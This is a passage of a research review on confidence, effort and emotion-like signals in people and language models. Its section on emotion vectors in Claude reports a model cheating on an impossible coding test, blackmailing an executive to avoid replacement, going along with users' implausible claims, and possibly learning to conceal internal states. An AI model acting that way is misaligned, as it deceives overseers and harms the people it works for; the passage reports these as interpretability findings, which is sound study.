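A feeling of knowing can even be very consistent and almost useless for predicting memory. In their first experiments, Nelson and Narens showed people pairs of numbers and words once and asked which answers they would recognise. People gave nearly the same judgments when asked again, but these hardly predicted recognition. A later experiment suggested that the pairs had never properly entered long-term memory. Among people who had recalled every pair once during study and took the test three weeks later, 86 percent had a positive gamma, compared with 63 percent of those who had seen each pair once and took the test immediately. The 63 percent was not reliably better than chance.

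### A retry rule for language models

Cao, Qin and colleagues built a version of this loop around language models in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (May 2026). They use terms from psychology more loosely than psychologists do. Their "feeling of knowing" is a rating that a model gives before attempting a problem, whereas Hart's participants had already failed to recall the answer. Their "judgment of learning" is the model's confidence in an answer it has just given; in psychology, the term means a prediction of later memory.

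The procedure has five steps:

1. The model rates from 0 to 1 whether it feels it knows the answer, and gives a short reason. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. The model solves the problem and rates its confidence from 0 to 1, again with a reason.
3. A decision rule uses the two ratings to accept the answer or request another attempt.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working. The prompt tells it to try a different approach.
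5. After at most four attempts, the same model, in a fresh conversation, picks the best one from the answers and the working, without seeing the ratings.

The prompt for the first rating suggests reasons such as recognising the type of problem or finding the notation unfamiliar. These are cue-familiarity judgments, so the rating may reflect little more than how familiar the problem looks.

Cao and colleagues tested the ratings of nine models on 100 problems kept separate from the main evaluation. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between the ratings and the actual success rate within groups of similarly rated answers, so 0 is perfect.

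| Model | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving | Calibration error before solving | Calibration error after solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.132 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
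| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |

The other two models were Claude Haiku 4.5, whose ratings before solving were only slightly better than chance, and Trinity, which solved 4 of the 100 problems. With only 100 problems, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The problems also mixed text, code and images, and pooling different kinds of task can raise the AUROC.

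GPT-OSS had the best discrimination after solving but poor calibration, so a fixed cut-off such as "retry below 0.5" would have worked badly for it. Cao and colleagues therefore fitted a separate decision rule for each model, using the same 100 problems. The rule for GPT-OSS converted its two ratings into a probability of being right, and the calibration error was only 0.056. This figure is probably a little optimistic, because they compared 134 versions of the rule for each model and kept the best.

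They ran the full procedure only on Sonnet, the one model that met all their targets for discrimination and calibration.

| Test | Questions | One attempt | With the retry procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert-level questions) | 668 | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 388 | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| R-Bench-V (problems with images) | 803 | 36.1% | 41.1% |
| All | 1,859 | 48.3% | 56.9% |

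Sonnet made 2.4 attempts per question on average, and the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and having a model choose among them cost $1.42 and reached only 53.7 percent.

Most of the gain came from questions on which Sonnet's confidence in its first answer was low. Accuracy rose from 16 to 42 percent in the group of questions with the lowest confidence, but fell slightly, from 67 to 64 percent, in the group with the highest.

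It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the gain. In a smaller comparison on 100 questions, Sonnet got 44.0 percent right with one attempt, 47.0 percent with the full procedure, and 45.7 percent when the questions to retry were chosen at random, with the same average number of attempts. The margin of error for the full procedure was about 10 points, so this comparison can't show which retry method works better. As with prompting a model to take a second look, some of the benefit may come from trying again.

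The ratings helped decide when to stop. First answers that the decision rule accepted were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent when the choice was random.

### Reasoning length and confidence

Cao and colleagues also checked whether models adjust their effort without an external rule. They compared how long each of the nine models reasoned on questions with low, medium and high ratings, and found no consistent pattern. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time when their ratings were high, while several models with publicly available weights reasoned for longer.

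The paper's title presents this as a failure to act on self-knowledge, but it isn't clear what models should have done. In Nelson and Narens's loop, a weak feeling of knowing leads to a shorter search, since more searching won't recover a fact that someone never learned. A model that gave up quickly on questions it had rated low before trying to solve them would be following the human pattern. The rating after solving can't have determined how long the model reasoned, because the model gives it once the reasoning is over.

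The comparison also used just 100 questions per model, with about 30 each in the low and high groups. It shows that models don't share a simple tendency to think longer when they report doubt, but confidence may still influence what they do.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In March 2026, Dharshan Kumaran, who also led the study of where stated confidence comes from, reported evidence with Daw and colleagues that language models use confidence when deciding whether to answer or abstain (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*). They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

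OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. Its earlier confidence in its particular answer predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 against 0.019. The researchers measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs, with the options in different orders.

Even so, GPT-4o didn't abstain very skilfully. It got 63.7 percent of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and only 69.1 percent of those it chose to answer. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

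To test whether confidence causes the decision to abstain, the researchers altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its state over 25 questions with high confidence and subtracted the average over 25 with low confidence. They then added this difference to the model's state, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2 percent of questions. Adding the difference lowered the rate to 7.0 percent at the strongest setting, and subtracting it raised the rate to as much as 66.5 percent.

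This shows that the altered part of the internal state controls abstention, but it shows less clearly that this part represents confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues selected the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may have contained a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence. In a further analysis, they attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering. But the model abstains when that option has the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the decision.

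In a further experiment, the researchers changed the instructions instead, telling models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its original confidence still predicted which questions it would decline. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46 percent.

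In a separate request, the models rated their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases to describe how likely their answer was to be right. These ratings predicted abstention in all four models even after the analysis included the probability-based measure, although they were worse than that measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. As with people's use of type size, a cue can be related to a decision more strongly than its validity justifies.

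The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested models in different situations. Kumaran and colleagues gave models an explicit option whose value depended on confidence, and the models chose whether to take it with a single token and no written reasoning. Cao and colleagues looked at the length of long reasoning traces, without prompting the models to adjust it. A model could use confidence in the first situation but not in the second, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to reasoning models.

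Even the decision to abstain depends on the prompt. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of the questions. Gemma hardly responded to the instructions about thresholds until the researchers reworded them. Most plausibly, models can act on confidence when something outside them, such as a prompt or the retry procedure, gives them a clear choice, but don't reliably do so otherwise.

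### Several attempts at one question

When Sonnet attempted a question more than once, its confidence barely changed. On the scale from 0 to 1, the median standard deviation of the ratings was 0.048 across attempts at the same question, compared with 0.270 across different questions.

The ratings also did not identify the best attempt. In the comparison on 100 questions, at least one of four attempts was right on 53. The attempt with the highest rating was right on 44, the same number as the first attempt. This is why Cao and colleagues hide the ratings when the model makes its final choice. In one example, Sonnet named four different Vietnamese provinces as the site of a Ming general's first major defeat, and in the final step picked the right one by comparing the reasoning.

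Comparing attempts at one question is a strong test of what a rating measures, because the question's difficulty stays the same. If a model makes an arithmetic slip in one attempt but not in the next, its confidence should be lower for the attempt with the slip if it reflects how each attempt went, and the same for both if it reflects only the question. Sonnet's ratings look more like the second case. The analysis of effort ratings suggested the same, but it relied on another model's estimate of difficulty, which could be wrong.

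Ratings could improve after solving and still be useless for choosing between attempts, because a model can also learn about the question from an attempt. For example, a problem may look routine but need a theorem the model doesn't know, and every attempt would reveal this. The result therefore need not conflict with the table of AUROCs, in which five of the six models with exact figures for both ratings discriminated better after solving than before.

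Ratings that vary little can still carry information about the attempt. If a model rated three wrong attempts 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 and a right one 0.25, the right one would still have the highest rating. Choosing the highest-rated attempt didn't yield better answers, which is stronger evidence that the ratings lack this information, but the test covered only 100 questions. On many of these, all four attempts were wrong, so no rating could have helped.

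The attempts were also not independent, because Sonnet saw its earlier ratings before each retry and may have stayed close to them for consistency. In normal use, it retried only the questions that the decision rule had marked as doubtful, which left less room for ratings to vary. Attempts made in separate conversations, on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, would better test whether its ratings reflect how each attempt went.

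## Comfort, pleasantness and distress

Someone can finish a calculation, say they are 80 percent sure of the result and still feel uneasy about it. If people feel this unease more often after mistakes, it carries information missing from the confidence rating. Psychologists use "affect" for all pleasant and unpleasant feelings, from lasting moods to reactions too slight to have a name. People's affect carries some information about a task, though most of that information seems to be about how easy the task was. Language models' ratings of pleasantness predicted correctness only weakly, and no one has tested whether their internal representations of emotion predict it better.

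### Why easy things feel pleasant

In *Mind at ease puts a smile on the face*, Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) tested whether ease is pleasant in itself. On a rival view, ease is neutral, and people attribute it to whatever the experimenter asks about. If so, people asked to rate how negatively they react to pictures should report stronger negative reactions to the ones that are easy to process.

In the first study, 16 students looked at 20 drawings of ordinary objects, such as a horse or a house. A degraded outline flashed for about 16 milliseconds before each drawing. Half of the outlines matched the drawing that followed, which makes the drawing easier to recognise. Electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling and the brow muscle used for frowning. These recordings can show a reaction too small to see.

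Half the students rated how positively they reacted to each drawing. Their cheek muscles were more active and their average ratings were higher after matching outlines than after mismatched ones (2.46 out of 4, compared with 2.19). The other students rated their negative reactions, and ease affected neither their ratings nor their muscles. In the second study, 22 students saw drawings for between 300 and 900 milliseconds. The longer they saw a drawing, the more active their cheek muscles were and the more they liked it, though none noticed that the durations differed.

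Both studies were small, and the difference in ratings in the first was significant only on a one-sided test. Still, two ways of making pictures easier to process had the same mildly pleasant effect. Winkielman and Cacioppo suggest that ease feels good because it signals progress towards recognising something, or shows that one knows enough to deal with it. If so, comfort would be a sign of success whenever ease is. The studies did not test this, because the students' tasks had no right or wrong answers.

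### Sensing that words belong together

Intuitions about words provide a test with right answers. "Milk", "cloud" and "rabbit" are all related to "white", while "dream", "ball" and "book" have no such link. People can tell linked triads from unlinked ones better than chance before they find the linking word. Topolinski (2009), in *A fluency-affect intuition model*, explains this ability in four steps:

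1. Reading a linked triad partly activates the linking word in memory.
2. The activated word makes the rest of the triad easier to read.
3. The unexpected ease produces a brief pleasant feeling.
4. The person takes the feeling as a sign that the words belong together.

In one of the supporting experiments, people checked whether triads contained a made-up word and were 57 milliseconds faster when the words were linked. In other experiments, people liked linked triads more, and their smiling muscles became more active while their frowning muscles relaxed. They did not know that some of the triads had a linking word.

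Topolinski and his colleague Fritz Strack then artificially changed people's ease or feelings. People saw each triad for 1.5 seconds and had half a second to judge whether the words belonged together. The table shows how often they said yes, excluding triads whose linking word they found.

| What the experimenters varied | Linked, easy or pleasant | Linked, hard or unpleasant | Unlinked, easy or pleasant | Unlinked, hard or unpleasant |
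|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or faint print | 36% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Smiling or frowning muscles | 39% | 27% | 22% | 13% |
| Happy or sad face, flashed after the triad | 34% | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| Pleasant or unpleasant words | 55% | 23% | 25% | 11% |

The happy faces made people readier to say yes to any triad, linked or not, and did not help them tell the two apart. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates of saying yes. That gives 0.57 after happy faces and 0.58 after sad ones. (The smiling experiment deserves less weight than the others. It had people hold a pen between their teeth, and in 2016 a project with 17 laboratories failed to reproduce the original finding that this makes cartoons seem funnier.)

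In another experiment, the researchers tested triads whose ease and pleasantness both pointed to the wrong answer. People said yes to 34 percent of unlinked triads made of pleasant words in clear print, but to only 24 percent of linked triads made of unpleasant words in faint print. The AUROC for that comparison is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Telling people to disregard the pleasantness of the words made no detectable difference, much as warnings about font size failed to remove the font-size illusion.

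### Feelings as information

These results fit Norbert Schwarz's feelings-as-information view, which holds that people treat the way they feel while thinking about something as their reaction to it. This works well when the thing caused the feeling. A student who feels uneasy while reading a proof may have half noticed a gap in it. But the unease could also come from a quarrel at breakfast, and the student may still take it as doubt about the proof.

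In 1983, Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested whether people rely on a feeling by offering them another explanation for it. People who had been relying on the feeling should then discount it. Topolinski describes a version that used word triads and background music. People who were told that the music would influence their emotional reactions could no longer tell linked triads from unlinked ones, while a control group still could. In a related comparison, people who attributed differences in ease to an outside source kept the ability. People therefore seem to consult the pleasant feeling rather than the ease that produces it.

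Comfort does not necessarily contain more information than ease. When Topolinski and Strack compared triads, people more often said yes to the ones they liked, and reading speed explained this relation. A researcher who has already measured how quickly someone worked might therefore learn little more by asking how pleasant the task was. However, people liked linked triads more without rating them as easier to read, so the person doing the task may notice small differences in ease as differences in comfort.

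The triad experiments did not compare comfort with confidence ratings, so they can't show whether comfort would add anything to those ratings. Comfort and confidence probably overlap a good deal. In Danek and Wiley's study of magic tricks, Aha! ratings rose with both pleasure and certainty.

Lasting moods can also affect how well people do the task. In earlier experiments that Topolinski discusses, a good mood improved people's ability to tell linked triads from unlinked ones, and a bad mood reduced it to chance. In his own experiments, the added feelings increased "yes" answers to both kinds of triad. So a bad mood could both make someone do worse and mislead them about how well they are doing.

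### Emotion representations in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal state of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", without using the word or its close synonyms. They averaged the model's internal state over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

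An emotion vector is a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to one emotion. Researchers can measure how strongly the vector is active at any token. They can also add it to the internal state or subtract it, which is called steering.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active.

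The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at that point, rather than keeping a running record of the model's mood. The same vectors are active for users, fictional characters and Claude's own replies, so high "desperate" activation could come from an email the model is reading. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that the vectors change the model's output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things.

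### Failing and impossible tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the "desperate" vector while Claude worked on a programming task that it could not complete honestly. Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and one test required the function to run faster than ordinary addition allows. The vector's activity was fairly low at first and rose as attempts failed. Claude then noticed that all the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, which a formula can sum almost instantly. The vector's activity was high as Claude decided to use this shortcut, and fell once the tests passed.

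This is weak evidence that the vector signals errors. It became more active after Claude had read the test results, which already showed that the attempt had failed. It became less active when Claude found a solution that passed the tests but defeated the purpose of the task. In another run, Claude's shortcut checked only ten entries before applying the formula, so it would have given wrong totals for some lists. The vector seems to have tracked whether Claude was meeting its immediate goal, which can differ from whether its answer was right.

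Some examples from Claude's training are closer to a metacognitive feeling, because the model had no test result to react to. The "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors were active when Claude checked an answer over and over, writing remarks such as "I keep second-guessing myself." But the researchers found these passages by looking for the strongest activations and did not report how often the answers were wrong, so it is unclear whether repeated checking tends to accompany mistakes or catch them.

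None of the paper's main experiments compared the vectors with whether answers to ordinary questions were right or wrong. It is therefore untested whether a vector such as "calm" or "unsettled" predicts correctness, either on its own or after accounting for difficulty and confidence.

### What steering changed

The researchers showed that the vectors affect what Claude does. The table gives the results of steering on the list task and in a blackmail scenario. In that scenario, an earlier version of the model, acting as an email assistant, learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Steering changed the model's internal state by 5 percent of its typical size.

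| Behaviour | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, with steering up to twice as strong, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent with the least "desperate" steering to about 70 percent with the most.

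Steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more inclined to go along with users' implausible claims. Without steering, it politely challenged a user who believed their paintings predicted the future. When steered toward "loving", it told the user to paint with intention instead of fearing their gift. Steering toward "calm" also reduced cheating, so a calm state could be a good or a bad sign depending on the task.

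In the terms used for human judgment, these results are evidence of cue utilization but not of cue validity. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026), there is strong evidence that models use emotion representations, but these have no direct equivalent of accuracy, because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation but not true or false. Researchers can still check whether an emotion vector predicts mistakes, as they can with a rating of pleasantness.

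### Distress between two answers

A model sometimes produces distress-like text when it seems to be caught between two answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing" and covers it, along with the emotion-related activity that accompanies it, in its assessment of the model's welfare. In one case, the model had worked out the right answer but kept giving a memorised wrong one, and wrote that a demon had possessed it.

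*Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern during training. The model tries to write a particular word, writes a different one, notices the mistake and then repeats it. It expresses confusion, anger and distress as the loop continues. It usually recovers and completes the task, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer.

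The distress in these loops accompanies a real error, because the model has just written the wrong word, but its implications for the final answer are less clear. If the model usually recovers, a user who discarded every answer after such a passage would lose many correct ones. To use distress as a warning, the user would need to know how often answers are wrong with and without it.

### Reports, representations and signs of error

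The evidence on models concerns three things that can occur separately:

- **A reported feeling** is text, such as a comfort rating of 8 out of 10 or a remark about being stuck.
- **An internal emotion representation** is a pattern in the model's internal state, such as the "calm" vector.
- **A valid sign of error** is anything that differs reliably between right and wrong answers. A report or a representation may or may not meet this standard.

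When the researchers steered Claude by adding its representation of "desperate" on the list task, it cheated every time, but its text showed no clear sign of distress. When they subtracted "calm" instead, it also cheated every time, but with outbursts in capital letters. A composed tone is therefore poor evidence that a representation of desperation is inactive.

Researchers can also directly change the emotion a model expresses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, identified parts of models that produce emotional expression and used them to control the emotion in the text. Researchers could therefore make a model sound cheerful or sad regardless of how well its task was going.

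### Training a model to sound composed

Developers may want to remove distressed language because it bothers users. Around the time of the Claude study, Soligo and co-workers studied such language in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed further training that reduces it. If distress had been a sign of error, this training could remove that sign without correcting the errors.

Suppose a model writes anxious remarks in 30 of every 100 wrong answers and 5 of every 100 right ones. As a sign of error, the remarks have an AUROC of about 0.63. Training the model to stay composed then reduces the remarks to 2 in every 100 answers, whether right or wrong. The AUROC falls to 0.5, though the model makes as many mistakes as before.

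If the training changed only the model's wording, an internal representation might still differ between right and wrong answers, and researchers could measure it directly. If the training also weakened the representation, that information would be lost too. Sofroniew and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the negative representations in place and teach the model to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty.

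Researchers compared the finished Claude model with an earlier version that had only learned to predict text, and found that training had changed how Claude described its own emotions. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the earlier version wrote that it wasn't sure and had no strong sense of self-preservation. The finished model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence." Training also made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active just before the model replied, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active.

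The vectors changed similarly for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, though somewhat more for the difficult ones. If the change were completely uniform, comfort ratings from the two versions would be hard to compare, but neither set would be less informative. The link between comfort ratings and errors weakens when training makes the ratings for right and wrong answers more alike. This could happen if training rewards a model for sounding equally composed about both.

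## How to test whether a model's reported feeling is a valid cue

Researchers have asked people and models about similar feelings, but rarely with the same questions, tasks or scores. The table compares the main cases. The scores for models are AUROCs. Most of the scores for people are gamma correlations, converted to the share of comparisons in which the rating favours the right answer. This conversion leaves out ties, so it slightly inflates people's scores.

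| Feeling | What people infer it from | Score in people | Score in models | What makes it fail | Measured alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Study time | 0.61–0.79 (for study time itself) | Not tested | Extra study for a reward | No |
| Truth of a repeated claim | Ease of processing | Depends on which claims get repeated | No score; repetition clearly raised truth ratings in two of four models | Frequent false claims | Partly; the earlier copies stayed in the model's input |
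| Rightness of a first answer | How fast it comes to mind | No single score | Not tested | Tempting wrong answers | No |
| Effort | Time spent | 0.59 | 0.68 | Working hard by choice | No; people did one kind of problem at a time |
| Difficulty | Conflict, speed, repetition | 0.66 | 0.56 | Cues unrelated to errors | No; models rated difficulty for students |
| Confidence | Speed, agreement among considerations | 0.70 | 0.66 | Deceptive questions | In a few studies |
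| Sudden insight | Unexpected ease, pleasure | 0.67–0.69 | No ratings; changes of course went with errors in mathematics | An Aha! from another source | No; researchers searched the models' text |
| Feeling of knowing | Familiarity, partial answers | 0.65 | 0.53–0.82 | Wrong fragments | No; people had already failed to recall the answer |
| Pleasantness | Ease | About 0.57 (word triads) | Below 0.65 in larger models | Moods, pleasant wording | No |

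Reported effort seems to be a better sign of being right in models than in people, but the two scores aren't comparable because the score for models combines 12 models and many tasks.

### Eight tests in order

The tests below are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most, and each rules out an explanation that the earlier ones leave open. The last two columns show how models' ratings of effort and confidence have performed on these tests so far.

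| Test | Explanation it rules out | Effort | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stability across wordings and repeated samples | The number is mostly noise or an effect of the wording | Passed in four models | Passed in four models, failed in a set of small ones |
| 2. Discrimination within a task as well as pooled | The rating only separates easy tasks from hard ones | Modest | From chance to very good |
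| 3. Right and wrong attempts at the same question | The rating describes only the question | Skipped | Weak pass |
| 4. Controls for length, outside difficulty ratings and other models' ratings | An outsider could supply the same information | Little left after difficulty; other models' ratings skipped | Little left after difficulty; no clear advantage over other models |
| 5. Added value over confidence | The rating is confidence under another name | Passed, but without a control for difficulty | Does not apply |
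| 6. Changing the cue while correctness stays fixed, and the reverse | The rating follows something that merely happened to go with correctness | Skipped | Mostly failed, in tests of related ratings |
| 7. Intervening on internal activations | The model works out the number afterwards from the question and answer | Skipped | Passed in one model |
| 8. People rating the same items | Differences between people and models come from the items | Skipped | Done in a few studies |

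A rating that passes the first two tests may already be useful for deciding which answers to check. The other tests mostly concern what the rating measures.

### Wording, repetition and spread

The first test is to ask for the same rating in several ways, and several times in the same way. In the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, effort ratings held up well when phrases replaced numbers. Confidence has a more mixed record. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats:

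- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing

The threshold set in advance was a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

Part of the reason is that 87 percent of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything. But the choices also contradicted the numbers. The models passed on 27 percent of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more, even though under this scoring answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. All five models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

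A model that does well when it reports confidence in one format may do poorly in another. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), three of Google's Gemma 3 models passed a validity screen that had them keep or withdraw their answers and bet on whether they were right. When they stated confidence as a number on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, their AUROCs were only 0.50, 0.51 and 0.57. The questions also differed, so the format may not fully explain the poor results.

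Researchers should also check how widely the ratings spread before calculating anything else. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that if nearly all the ratings are at the maximum, the ranking of answers by confidence is lost as soon as the model gives its ratings, and no later analysis can recover it.

Very stable ratings can also be a warning sign. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for one rating at a time, each request also produced a new attempt at the question, yet the ratings barely changed. This stability is reassuring if the attempts were equally good, but if some succeeded and others failed, it suggests that the ratings depended on the question rather than the attempt.

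### Pooled and within-task discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, rating its effort at 2 on each, and 100 hard ones, rating its effort at 8 on each. It gets 90 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones right. Pairing each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 comparisons.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Comparisons | Lower effort on |
|---|---|---|---|
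| Easy | Hard | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | The right answer |
| Hard | Easy | 30 × 10 = 300 | The wrong answer |
| Easy | Easy | 90 × 10 = 900 | Neither (tie) |
| Hard | Hard | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Neither (tie) |

With ties counting as half, the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81. Every comparison within the easy questions or within the hard questions is a tie, so the AUROC in each group is 0.50.

For two groups of equal size with success rates p₁ and p₂, a rating that only separates the groups has a pooled AUROC of:

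AUROC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₂) / [2 × (p₁ + p₂) × (2 − p₁ − p₂)]

With success rates of 90 and 30 percent, the score is 0.81. With 70 and 50 percent, it is 0.60, although the overall success rate is 60 percent in both cases. Someone assembling a benchmark could therefore change the score by 0.21 just by choosing different questions.

A real improvement in self-monitoring would change the pooled AUROC much less. In the example, only 3,000 of the 9,600 comparisons are between answers in the same group. If the rating improved enough to get 70 percent of those right, the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.81 to 0.88.

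As this arithmetic predicts, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that a model's ratings discriminated better in subject areas where its accuracy varied more between tasks. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.54 for ratings of effort, understanding, ability and confidence, and at most 0.31 for the affective ratings. Researchers should therefore report discrimination within tasks as well as pooled across them.

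A model's confidence can also be well calibrated and still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on the 842 questions that had both measures. They first adjusted the confidence labels to fit the models' actual success rates. Stated confidence then had a smaller calibration error than agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution, which measures how far the success rates of differently rated answers spread around the average. The models got 28 percent of these questions right, and the adjusted confidence stayed fairly close to that figure. Confidence of 28 percent on every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give no information about which answers were right.

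Stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones very well within one task. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 for a DeepSeek model and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek got about 90 of them right, so its AUROC depends on only about nine mistakes. Trivia questions also vary widely in obscurity, so even a score from a single task may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

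### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing right and wrong attempts at one question removes its difficulty altogether. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, did this with nine models and four sets of reasoning problems. They sampled 30 answers to each question and defined within-question discrimination as:

WQD = comparisons in which the right answer has higher confidence / all comparisons of a right and a wrong answer to the same question

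The model's confidence rating on a scale of 0 to 100 scored 56.1 percent. The probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was right scored 62.3 percent. The formula as printed gives no credit for ties, and the 0-to-100 rating is often the same for different answers, so if the researchers applied the formula literally, 56.1 percent understates how well that rating performs.

These results are weak but better than chance, and they had a practical benefit. When the researchers took a vote weighted by confidence, ten answers weighted by the 0–100 rating did as well as about 14 unweighted answers, and ten weighted by the probability did as well as about 19. Within-question discrimination correctly predicted which measures would help the vote most, but calibration did not.

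Cao and colleagues found no benefit from choosing the attempt that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highest, but the model could see its earlier ratings. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a better design, sampling each answer independently.

Only questions with both right and wrong answers count in this test, and those with an even split count most. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers gives 225 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to compare, while one with 27 right and 3 wrong gives 81. Researchers should therefore choose questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

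No one appears to have run the test on effort ratings, although it would be easy to run. If effort ratings depend only on the question, they should score about 50 percent.

Passing such a test wouldn't prove that a model has private information about its attempts. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that human readers were more likely to notice poor reasoning in the answers that models had rated low. Some signs of poor reasoning are evidently visible in the text, where another model could find them too.

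### Length, difficulty and other observers

The next step is to compare the model's reported feeling with what an outsider could work out. Effort ratings still predicted correctness well after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for length, but added little once they controlled for Claude Opus 4.7's estimates of difficulty.

Opus's ratings are guesses about difficulty, and measurements would make a better control. Li and colleagues show how to get them. They treated 21 models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to the models' right and wrong answers:

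P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

In the Rasch model, θ is a language model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance for one of difficulty 2. To use this as a control, researchers would estimate β from the results of language models other than the one being tested, then check whether adding the tested model's self-rating improves the prediction. The Rasch model assumes that the same questions are hard for all language models, so it doesn't predict successes and failures peculiar to one of them. A self-rating that contains private information should help predict those.

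This works only if the questions are hard enough. In the study by Li and colleagues, three-quarters of the medical questions were each solved by at least 90 percent of the models, which leaves little information for ranking those questions.

Another useful control is a simple classifier given only the words of a question. Without it, a signal in a model's internal states can look like self-knowledge even when the question's wording is just as predictive. Ghosh and colleagues trained such a classifier to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal states and recorded the earliest layer at which these became informative. On 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual task, the internal classifier at that layer did no better than the words-only classifier.

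Finally, other models should rate the same questions and answers. Such comparisons of confidence ratings have found that a model predicts its own correctness little or no better than other models do. No one has reported testing whether a model's effort ratings predict its own mistakes better than another model's ratings do.

### What a rating adds to confidence

A second rating is worth collecting only if adding it predicts correctness better than confidence alone. Adding effort ratings did this in several models, but the analysis didn't control for difficulty at the same time, so effort might help only because it follows difficulty more closely than confidence does. Analyzing confidence, measured difficulty and effort together would settle this, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues already have most of the data.

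Confidence should also get a finer scale, so that a second rating can't add information just by breaking ties.

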